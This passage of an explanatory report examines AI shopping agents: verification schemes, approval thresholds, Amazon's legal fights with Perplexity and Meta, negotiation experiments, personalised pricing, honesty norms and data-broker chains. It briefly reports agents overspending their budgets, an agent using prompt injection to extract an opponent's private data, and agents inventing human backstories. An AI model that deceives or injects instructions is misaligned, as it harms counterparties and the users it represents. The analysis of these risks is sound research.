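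| Scheme | Who runs the agent? | For whom does it act? | What may it commit to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | The operator publishes an "agent card," which it can sign | Depends on the login the two sides use | No built-in limit, but AP2 can add one |
| UCP with AP2 | The shop signs its checkout | A mandate links the purchase to the user | Conditions in the mandates |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The shop recognises the platform that sends the order | The platform vouches for the user | A payment token with a maximum amount, an expiry date and one named shop |
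| Card networks | The network registers agents, and shops can verify them | A token links the agent to a cardholder's account | Limits attached to the token |

UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes how the two protocols work together. The shop signs the checkout, and the mandate from the user's side must contain the whole checkout, including the shop's signature. Neither side can later change the terms without invalidating a signature, which should help in a dispute.

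None of these schemes establishes that a shop will deliver what it describes. A card network can expel a fraudulent merchant, but usually after some customers have lost money.

### When to ask the user

A provider could have the user approve every purchase, but she delegated the task to save effort. Under AP2, a merchant that isn't sure it can meet her conditions may require her to confirm the purchase, and her bank can require its usual extra security step. Otherwise, the provider has to decide when to interrupt her.

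The simplest rule is a price threshold. Users understand it, and software can enforce it. But an agent with a $100 threshold could buy nine accessories at $99 each without asking, so the rule should also apply to total spending over a day or a week.

A threshold also ignores whether she can undo the purchase. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong $895 refrigerator. If the dealer takes it back for a $60 collection fee, buying without asking her costs her $3 on average. If the sale is final, it costs her about $45. The price is the same in both cases, but only the final sale clearly justifies asking her. The same reasoning applies to signing a contract or sending a medical record, where there may be no price.

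A third possibility is for the agent to ask the user before the first purchase from an unfamiliar seller, since fake shops depend on customers who don't know them. But a new dealer with a better price then has to wait for an answer, while established shops make sales without interruption. A provider that also owns a shop could use this rule to favour itself.

People stop reading when they are asked too often, so a provider can't solve the problem by asking as often as possible in all three cases. There is little evidence about real users of shopping agents, so the best available evidence comes from older software. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants in their study paid attention to the permissions an Android app requested at installation. Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings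 about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. Firefox users clicked through a tenth of warnings about malware and phishing.

People evidently heed some warnings, depending on the design and the danger. But a browser warning appears when something may be wrong, while most questions from a shopping agent will concern good purchases. If 19 of 20 requests deserve approval, the user gets into the habit of approving them.

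An agent should probably ask for approval rarely and, when it does, show what has changed since the user's instruction. If the screen says only "Approve $895?", she may tap yes without noticing that the refrigerator is 72 centimetres wide and the gap for it is 70, so the screen should state both widths. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should take those figures from the signed checkout and her original request, because an agent under a seller's influence could write a misleading summary.

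### Whether shops have to let agents in

All this assumes that the shop will deal with the agent, but some shops block agents. Some do so by accident, because security systems can mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies websites in bulk (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*). Other blocks are deliberate, and Amazon's is the most important.

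Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself, scrapes account data and appears to store customers' login details. Amazon argues that agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as delivery apps should with restaurants. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them, but it didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block.

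These concerns are reasonable, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a thief with a stolen password can't protect its customers well. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages. Its interest may differ from the customer's here, since she may have sent an agent to avoid those pages. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider contest over who controls the relationship with the customer.

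Other retailers take positions in between. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket. Amazon is also building its own agent. By PYMNTS's figures, 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's website, so an agent that can't use the site misses a large part of the market.

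The argument for a right to be represented is that a customer may choose her own tools. If she can ask a friend to compare refrigerators for her, a shop shouldn't be able to insist that she do it alone or use the shop's assistant. The argument against it is that the shop pays to handle automated traffic and is normally free to set conditions for using its website.

The leading case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that shops in users' Amazon accounts. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)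 reports that on 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban) on the ground that the user's permission couldn't replace Amazon's.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief for Perplexity with Mozilla and others. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains that the court found Amazon unlikely to win under the hacking laws because the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The court added that a ban would "impair consumer choice," and on 10 September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

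This victory is narrow. Retail Insight Network reports that the court confined its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether agents might break other laws. The court did not order Amazon to admit anyone, and Amazon blocked Muse ten days after its latest defeat. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. Constantin reports that Amazon claims data from Perplexity's servers contradicted what Perplexity had told the judges. The contract argument could matter more to users than the hacking laws, because Amazon's customers have accepted its conditions of use, which Amazon cites in its message to Muse users.

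The dispute also gives agents a reason to pose as human customers, since shops can easily block agents that identify themselves. If regulators want agents to identify themselves, they will probably have to limit the reasons a shop can refuse them, for example to fraud, excessive traffic or unsafe handling of passwords.

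## Bargaining against a more capable agent

A spending cap keeps the woman's agent from exceeding her budget, but it doesn't get her a good price. She will pay up to $900 and the dealer will accept as little as $600, which leaves $300 to divide, called the surplus in economics. An even split would put the price at $750, but a dealer who learns her limit can charge $900 and keep the whole surplus.

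The division depends partly on who can afford to wait. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational bargainers would share a surplus if they took turns making offers and delay cost them both something. Suppose that after each round a deal is worth only a fraction *b* of its earlier value to the buyer and a fraction *s* to the seller. If the buyer makes the first offer, her share is

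(1 − *s*) / (1 − *bs*).

If each side loses 2% per round, *b* and *s* are both 0.98, her share is just over half, and she pays $748. But her insulin is getting warm, so waiting is worse for her than for the dealer. If she loses 10% per round and the dealer still loses 2%, her share falls to 17% and she pays $849. The model assumes each side knows the other's limit and how much the other minds waiting, but a real dealer would have to guess both. Still, being in a hurry can cost her about $100 even if the dealer's agent is no better than hers.

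### Two markets with real goods

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a classified-ads market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting anyone.

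The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants did not learn which copy counted until they had filled in a survey. It was one of the all-Opus copies, in which the agents had struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in the belongings they had sold and handed them over.

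The real sales show that agents can trade on people's behalf, but the comparison of strong and weak agents uses deals that nobody carried out. In copies of the market where some people had Opus and others had the weaker Haiku, agents for people with Opus agreed about two more deals each. For items that sold in more than one copy, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

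The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. Participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The survey also asked them to rank their results from all four copies. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed copy and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. A real customer would find it even harder to notice that her agent was weaker, because she sees only one result.

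Sellers who asked for a tough negotiator didn't sell for significantly more once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for one didn't pay less.

A second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), looked more closely at instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for something they would like better. They also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agent understood their tastes. Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions.

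The model again mattered more than the instructions. In *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Colliander (2026) reports on an experiment with 201 employees. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching the model from Haiku to Opus raised the score by about six times that amount.

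But the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their users. An agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, and it probably is, but it would be a poor basis for bargaining over a refrigerator. If the dealer offers $60 off for delivery on Monday, even a skilled negotiating agent can't judge the offer without knowing whether the woman could borrow space in a neighbour's refrigerator over the weekend.

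### What the simulations add

The participants in both markets were colleagues using one company's agents, and none of them was trying to make a living from the others. Researchers have so far relied on simulations to study what happens when a shopper's agent deals with a seller that wants a profit.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy from and sell to each other. The goods were electronics, vehicles and houses with real retail prices. The seller's agent was also given an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget, which it was told not to exceed and to reveal only if necessary. The two agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

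The buyers' agents broke their budgets in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a customer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. The agent probably treated the discount from the usual $1,000 as a success. The breaches happened only when the budget was below the retail price, partly because the experiment included budgets too small for any profitable sale, to test whether agents would walk away. But people with little money will face that situation most often.

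Generous budgets caused a different problem. The buyers' agents tended to accept the first price below their limit, and some paid more than the listed price. This often happened after the seller asked for the agent's budget and the agent revealed it. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the agent accepted. If the woman's refrigerator is on sale to everyone for $790, her $900 limit could make her worse off than a customer who just clicks "buy". The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 didn't make this mistake.

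In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, a weak agent buying from a strong one paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. In Project Deal, the buyers' disadvantage was about 12% of the average price. On a $750 refrigerator, 2% is $15 and 12% would be roughly $90, but neither percentage transfers well to such a purchase. The average payment in the first comparison was $1.4 million, so houses must dominate it, and a used bike has no list price to keep a weak agent from overpaying badly. A weak agent was much more costly for sellers, who earned 7% to 14% less than sellers with strong agents, so shops have more reason than shoppers to pay for a good model.

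In simulated negotiations, more capable models were better at avoiding contracts that lost money, but capability was a less reliable guide to who got the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the best models never. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In the refrigerator case, a buyer with a 40% share would pay $780, and one with a 70% share would pay $690. When Alibaba's best model was the seller against the other companies' best models, it kept only 27% of the surplus.

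A model that sells well may still buy poorly. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique et al., 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best sellers among six models but did poorly as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents in both roles. The seller always spoke first, and its opening price correlated strongly with the final price (0.78 when Claude played itself and 0.91 when Gemini did). This doesn't prove that the opening price caused the outcome, but it suggests that a buyer's agent should have its own estimate of a fair price before it hears the seller's offer.

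The largest study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), gave every agent the same model but different instructions. People from more than 50 countries wrote the instructions, and every agent then negotiated with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The 2025 version covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu give the later total as 182,812.

Friendly agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another. When they reached a deal, though, friendly agents got less from it, while dominant agents got more. For the woman, a friendly agent makes sense if only one dealer can deliver by Friday. If ten can, she can easily replace a lost deal, so a firmer agent is probably better.

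These results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that instructions hardly matter, but Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini throughout, so they couldn't compare the effect of instructions with that of a better model. Their contestants also refined their instructions over several days of practice, whereas a participant in Project Deal might just have asked for a hard bargainer. Liang and Xu found that the patience they assigned to each agent accounted for 90% of the differences in shares that their design could explain. Instructions seem to affect the result more when they tell an agent how long to hold out than when they tell it what tone to take.

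| Experiment | What was at stake | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal, the copy that counted | 186 real sales | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Project Deal, mixed copies | Deals nobody carried out | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Project Swap | Real books but no money, then simulated re-runs | Claude models, including Haiku and Opus |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nothing (simulation) | Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1 |
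| Ríos and colleagues | Nothing (simulation) | Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Nothing (simulation) | GPT-4o-mini |
| Liang and Xu | Nothing (simulation) | Nine models, up to GPT-5.2 |

Newer models have since replaced almost all of these. The blunders are probably now rare in the best current models, since they were already disappearing within Liang and Xu's sample. The gap between strong and weak agents is less likely to close, because sellers can upgrade too.

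### Prices made for one customer

A dealer with better information can have the advantage even if its agent is no more capable than the customer's. Personalised pricing means charging a customer according to what the seller knows or guesses about her. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which everyone's price rises on a busy day.

Suppose 30% of a dealer's customers would pay $900 for the refrigerator and 70% would pay $700. The dealer will accept no less than $600. If it has to choose one price, $700 earns it $100 from every customer, while $900 earns it $300 from 30% of them, or $90 on average. So it charges $700, and the woman, who would have paid $900, gains $200. If the dealer can tell the two groups apart, perhaps because people who need delivery by Friday are usually desperate, it charges her $900 and the others $700. Its average profit rises to $160 per customer, and her gain disappears.

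Economists also argue that personalised prices can help people with less money. If half of a dealer's customers would pay $900 for a refrigerator and the other half only $700, a dealer with a single price might choose $900, and the second group would go without. With personalised prices, they could buy one for $700. This benefit depends on sellers responding to how much people can pay and not to how urgently they need something, so a buyer who is both poor and desperate might not receive it.

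There is more evidence that sellers can do this than that they are doing it. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that pricing firms offered tools that could draw on a shopper's location and browsing history, but the staff did not measure how often shops used these tools to set individual prices. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative found that volunteers checking the same groceries on Instacart at the same time saw prices that differed by up to 23%. Instacart said it was testing prices at random and not using personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. For agents, the clearest evidence still comes from the simulations in which sellers raised their offers to match a budget they had just learned.

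Agents might make it easier for sellers to work out how much a buyer will pay. A shop can already learn a lot from an agent's search filters, and if the agent identifies its provider, the shop can probably guess the model too. After a few thousand negotiations, the seller could learn how much that model usually concedes and in which round. Someone who buys a refrigerator every ten years or so learns nothing comparable about the dealer. Her agent's provider could learn it by pooling results across its users, but it would then hold a valuable record of what they were willing to pay.

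Disclosure laws partly address personalised pricing. Since 2022, EU law has required online traders to tell consumers before a purchase if they have personalised the price by automated means. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Neither notice includes the price another customer would have paid, which is what the user needs to know. The laws also apply less clearly to a price that two agents negotiate than to a price on a web page.

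A notice about personalised pricing may be more useful to an agent than to a person, because an agent will read it every time and can act on it. The agent could request the price again without signing in, giving a general area instead of the user's postcode and leaving out the delivery date. If the second price is lower, the agent has found a saving and some evidence of personalised pricing. A shop would prevent this check by requiring every agent to sign in before seeing a price.

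### Protections that don't depend on skill

The simplest protection is a price check outside the model. The payment mandate described earlier provides one, and would have prevented the iPhone purchase. Liang and Xu recommend a similar automatic check for weaker models, to block any contract that would lose the company money. For consumers, it is worth adding a second rule that the agent never pays more than the shop's public price. Neither rule helps a consumer get a price lower than that.

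If a separate program holds the $900 limit, it could give the model a lower target, such as $720. The agent would have to go back to the program or the woman before offering more. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, agents with the smallest budgets got discounts nearly nine percentage points larger than those with the largest. Part of that gap arises because an agent with a small budget can only close a deal at a low price. A target below the dealer's cost would only waste time. In the simulations, some weak agents kept haggling until they ran out of rounds, long after the seller had named its final price.

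Competing offers help her more. Suppose three dealers stock the same model, and the lowest prices they would accept are $600, $640 and $700. If each keeps undercutting the others, the third drops out at $700 and the second at $640, and the woman pays the first dealer slightly less than $640. She keeps about $260 of the $300. Her limit has no effect on the price, so it matters much less if the dealers learn it. Her agent also doesn't need to be good at haggling. It has to ask for offers on exactly the same terms, wait for all of them, tell each dealer the best one so far, and pick the lowest. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest auctions for a related purpose, dividing resources fairly among agents.

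This works only if several dealers compete. It fails if their agents coordinate, or if only one dealer can deliver by Friday. Every dealer that receives the request also learns that she is looking for a refrigerator.

A minimum standard for agents would address the gap in skill. According to Colliander, the Project Swap researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price, and with brokers and advisers who have to pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need something similar, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The test of understanding may be more valuable, given how much the agents in that experiment didn't know. A standard for bargaining is hard to define. An agent that passes in January may be outclassed in June if sellers upgrade, and a single score wouldn't show whether an agent is good at buying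 or only at selling. A sensible test would have the agent buy from several current sellers' agents, and would be repeated whenever either side's models change.

Colliander reports that Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, told the *Financial Times* that strong models could give negotiating help to people who could never afford a representative, but could widen the gap if the models mostly go to those with the most resources. A licence that only expensive agents could get would widen it further.

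Fixed prices avoid the problem. If everyone pays $790, a person with no agent gets the same deal as a person with the best one. Most web shops already work this way, and there is a good case for keeping fixed prices for ordinary goods. But a fixed price isn't necessarily low, and it protects nobody if the shop shows each visitor a different price. A compromise would let agents bargain down from a public price that the shop must honour. Customers with weak agents would still pay more than others, but never more than the public price.

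A cooling-off period lets the customer undo a bad deal. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, with exceptions such as hotel bookings for fixed dates. American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases. The right only helps a customer who finds out that she overpaid, and the participants in Project Deal mostly didn't. Her agent could keep checking prices for two weeks after the sale. But if returning the refrigerator costs $60, it isn't worth returning to recover a $40 overpayment, and she would need somewhere else to keep the insulin in the meantime.

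### How honest the agent should be

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander, the company wants to understand how lawyers push a client's case while still aiming for a reasonable outcome. It has considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) adds that Anthropic is working on norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. The company declined to comment, and the reports rely on unnamed sources.

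Lawyers are a useful comparison because their rules separate silence, bluffing and lying. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. Under a comment on the rule, statements about the price a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of fact, because everyone expects some posturing about them. By this standard, the woman's agent could refuse to reveal her limit and could probably bluff that she won't go above $700, but it could not invent a $620 offer from another dealer.

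There are reasons to hold agents to a stricter standard that also rules out the $700 claim. Two experienced lawyers know the convention, but a dealer's agent may take the statement literally and end the talks. A provider's agents also negotiate millions of times, so if they habitually bluff, sellers will learn to ignore what they write, including true statements about a competing offer. An agent can bargain well enough by saying "she would like to pay $700", which is true.

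People usually defend bluffing by arguing that an honest agent will lose to a dishonest one. Sellers aren't free to lie either, since consumer law generally forbids them to mislead customers about things like price and stock, but a customer will seldom be able to prove the lie. Nobody has measured how much an honest agent loses in a market with real money. In Project Swap, ruthless agents gained very little, which is mildly encouraging, although ruthless agents aren't necessarily dishonest and colleagues swapping books have little reason to cheat. Competing offers also help an honest agent, because a real quote from another dealer is worth more than an invented one.

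Agents can also make false statements without any plan to deceive. One participant in Project Deal asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It told a seller that its boots were full of holes from walking, and got a $75 bike for $65. The people involved presumably enjoyed the joke, but a shop's agent might treat a story of hardship as true and grant a discount meant for people in need. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, another agent mentioned that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects Claude had slipped into playing a human. A rule against deliberate lies wouldn't cover this, so a provider would have to check factual claims against the information the agent has about its user.

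In one of Vaccaro's negotiations, an agent tried to get private information from its opponent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the other model obeys them. This resembles theft more than lying or bluffing, and no user should be able to authorise it. The risk of such attacks justifies some suspicion, but an agent that treats every message as an attack will miss good offers. Anthropic reportedly wants its agents to be wary without becoming "paranoid".

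Fairness to the other side is separate from honesty, and harder to reconcile with loyalty to the user. 凤凰网 reports that some cooperative agents in the book swap deliberately accepted a book their user ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Colleagues might well want that, but it is much less clear why the woman's agent should leave an appliance dealer an extra $50. If it did, a provider that also earns money from dealers could conveniently use fairness as an excuse. The user should decide whether an agent gives up some of their money for a fair result, and recording that decision is perhaps the best use for the signed document.

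Her deadline is the hardest case for an honest agent, because the dealer may ask whether she is in a hurry. Liang and Xu found that a principal can gain by setting an agent to bargain more patiently than her real circumstances would suggest. Her agent can do that without lying by declining to discuss her schedule and taking its time over each reply. It would be lying if it wrote that she could easily wait until next month.

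## Controlling what happens to the data after the deal

Suppose the woman's agent did mention the insulin when it pressed for early delivery. After the new refrigerator arrives, the dealer still has the message and can pass it to another company, which can pass it on again. Neither the woman nor her agent takes part in these transfers, so her protection depends on the law and on whatever the dealer agreed to before it received the message.

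### From the dealer to an insurer

The dealer wants to know why customers buy, so it gives its agent's conversations to an analytics firm, whose software tags hers "medicine, urgent". The dealer later sells its tagged customer records to a data broker. The broker matches her address with its own files and adds her household to a list of people who probably have diabetes. When she applies for life insurance months later, the insurer buys the broker's data on her.

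This chain is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have documented a shop's chat reaching an insurer. But companies already carry out each step in it with other data.

| Who has the fact | What she could find out | What she could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | What it stores about her, if she asks for a copy | In the EU and California, she can ask it to delete the conversation or object to its sale |
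| Analytics firm | In the EU, its name, if she asks the dealer | Very little directly, but the dealer has to pass on her deletion request |
| Data broker | That it exists, from the public registers of a few American states | Further sales, if she finds the broker and it can match her to a record |
| Insurer | In the US, the source of a consumer report that led to a higher price or a refusal | She can dispute errors, but the insulin is no error |

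Her best chance to control her data is at the dealer, before there are several copies, but she has no reason to suspect anything then. The insurer's notice comes after the damage is done, and the insurer has to send it only if the broker's product legally counts as a consumer report, which a marketing list might not.

Her rights depend heavily on where she lives. EU law generally requires explicit consent for using health data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU Court of Justice held that people can normally demand the names of the companies that received their data. Californian law entitles her to know only the kinds of recipient. Washington State's My Health My Data Act is stricter than most American laws. It covers health information that a company has inferred, so it could well apply to the tag, and it requires her signed authorisation before anyone sells that information.

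### What brokers sold, and to whom

The best records of this trade come from the FTC's cases, most of which concern the locations of people's phones. The companies settled, so these are mainly allegations. (Mobilewalla, which kept data from auctions it had lost, was one of them.)

The case closest to the insulin example is the FTC's 2024 action against X-Mode, now called Outlogic. X-Mode collected location data from its own apps, code inside other companies' apps, and other brokers. It had hundreds of clients, in fields from real estate to finance. For a clinical research company, it picked out people around Columbus, Ohio, who had visited certain medical offices and then a pharmacy or infusion centre. Those visits suggested a person's illness, so the client didn't need medical records. X-Mode also failed to honour some Android users' requests to opt out of tracking.

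X-Mode's contracts limited resale, but at least two customers broke those limits, according to the complaint quoted in The Markup's *Federal Trade Commission Sanctions Location Data Broker X-Mode* (2024). In 2021, X-Mode sued a customer, Nybsys, alleging that it had resold raw data to several companies, including one that X-Mode had banned. The suit was dismissed a year later. Outlogic's president responded that the FTC's investigation had found no misuse of data and that the contracts had always forbidden clients to link the data to places such as clinics. Even so, if a broker struggles to enforce its own contracts, the people in its database have little hope of enforcing them, because they aren't parties to them.

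Gravy Analytics, a larger operation, claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, according to the FTC, and its data went to commercial and government users. It sold lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions or visited places of worship. The FTC alleges that it kept using people's data after learning they had not given informed consent.

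Kochava, whose data came from hundreds of millions of devices, fought the FTC in court for nearly four years. The judge refused to dismiss the case, accepting that an invasion of privacy can itself be the substantial injury that American law requires. This supports the view that no further harm is needed, a point on which the commissioners disagreed in the Mobilewalla case.

General Motors' data was passed on in almost the same way as in the insulin example. Its OnStar service recorded some drivers' locations every three seconds, along with hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. The FTC alleges that GM sold this data to consumer reporting agencies without drivers' consent, and that insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) names LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk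 as brokers that could sell the data to insurers. Some drivers found out only when their insurance changed, and one told GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." GM closed the programme less than two months after *The New York Times* reported on it.

### What the orders require

| Company and final order | Limits on later use | Data it already had or had sold |
|---|---|---|
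| X-Mode, 2024 | No sale or use of sensitive location data | Delete it and any products made from it, unless people consented or the data no longer identifies them or reveals sensitive places |
| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | The same, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement | The same, and tell customers of the past three years about the requirement |
| Kochava, 2026 | No sale or disclosure of sensitive location data, unless the person expressly consents and has asked for the service that uses it | Strip out identities or sensitive places, or show consent, and notify customers of the past two years |
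| General Motors, 2026 | No location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and consent before collection for 20 years | Let drivers request a copy and ask for deletion |

The duty to delete products made from the data is important because the woman would gain nothing if the analytics firm deleted her message but kept the tag "medicine, urgent".

The Kochava order comes closest to providing a deletion receipt. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Kochava's data-broking subsidiary must tell people on request who received their precise location, unless it offers to forward deletion requests to every recipient. If it does, it must ask each recipient for written confirmation and send the person any confirmations that arrive within 90 days. But the order does not bind Kochava's customers, so a recipient can fail to answer. It also covers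 only companies that received the data directly from Kochava, so people do not learn who bought it from those companies. Kochava must report a customer once it determines that the customer broke its contract by sharing the data, but the order does not require it to audit customers.

In Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, three former federal officials criticise the Kochava order as weaker than the X-Mode order. The Kochava order doesn't stop the company from using sensitive location data itself, and it doesn't expressly forbid keeping data indefinitely. A broker under such an order could still use the data to decide which offers or prices a person sees.

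### How a choice travels with the data

The European advertising industry has tried to send people's choices along with their data. Its trade body, IAB Europe, introduced the Transparency and Consent Framework in 2018. When a visitor answers a website's cookie banner, software records the purposes for which she lets her data be used and the companies that may use it. It encodes her answers as a short string of characters, stores the string in her browser and copies it into the bid requests that describe her. Each recipient is supposed to decode the string and follow her choices.

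A much simplified string might be 1000 101. The first four digits stand for purposes. She lets companies store information on her phone (1) but refuses to let them make basic use of her data to choose advertisements, build an advertising profile of her, or use such a profile (000). The last three digits stand for companies, and she has accepted the first and third. The third company may therefore set a cookie but not build a profile, and the second may do neither. Companies that rely on a legal ground other than consent complicate this. The weakness is that her refusal arrives in the same message as her data, so if an exchange sends the second company the request anyway, that company can ignore her refusal and use the data.

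The consent signal is often wrong before it leaves the website. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined 1,426 European websites that used the framework. On 141 of them, the banner registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 stored consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) checked 97,000 websites popular in the EU, with all kinds of banners. They estimate that 65.4% of the sites that offered a way to refuse probably collected data after a refusal. Both studies observed what happened in the browser. It is much harder to measure whether a company further down the chain obeys the string, because outsiders can't see into its database.

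Courts have ruled on who is responsible for the string. Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in 2022, and IAB Europe objected that it only wrote the standard. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that the string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that a body that sets binding rules for recording people's choices can share legal responsibility for that recording, but is not automatically responsible for what others later do with the data. On 14 May 2025 the Market Court in Brussels annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, but reached the same conclusion about the string and IAB Europe's responsibility for it, and kept the fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for what happens in the auctions.

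Organisations now writing standards for agents could also become responsible if they set a format for recording users' privacy choices. Even an accurate record of those choices wouldn't settle whether the consent is valid. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that advertising auctions need prior consent under EU law, and that publishers and advertising firms may find it impossible to explain clearly enough what will happen to the data.

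### Do Not Track and its successor

Two browser settings show how much the effect of a privacy signal depends on the law. From 2011, browsers could send websites a signal called Do Not Track, but companies never agreed on what it required them to do. When Microsoft switched it on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice. A 2013 California law only required websites to disclose how they responded to such signals, so a site could lawfully say that it ignored them. The web standards body W3C closed its working group on the signal in January 2019. Apple removed the setting that year, partly because trackers could use the signal to help tell browsers apart, and Firefox removed it in 2025.

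Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, uses almost the same technique, in which the browser adds a short signal to each request. But Californian rules require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share the visitor's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. About a dozen American states now require companies to honour such signals, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to offer one.

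Companies don't always obey the signal, even where the law requires it. In 2025 Consumer Reports visited 40 online retailers with the signal on, then looked for their ads elsewhere. Twelve of the retailers appeared to ignore the signal. The signal also wouldn't stop the dealer from keeping the woman's message or having an analytics firm study it on the dealer's behalf, because neither is a sale.

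Using an agent can also keep the signal from reaching the dealer. The woman may have switched it on in her phone's browser, but an agent like Muse uses its own browser in the cloud, so the dealer receives her choice only if the agent provider sends it. When two agents communicate through a data interface, there may be no browser to send the signal. Providers could easily fix this by copying the user's setting into everything the agent sends.

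### How deletion works in practice

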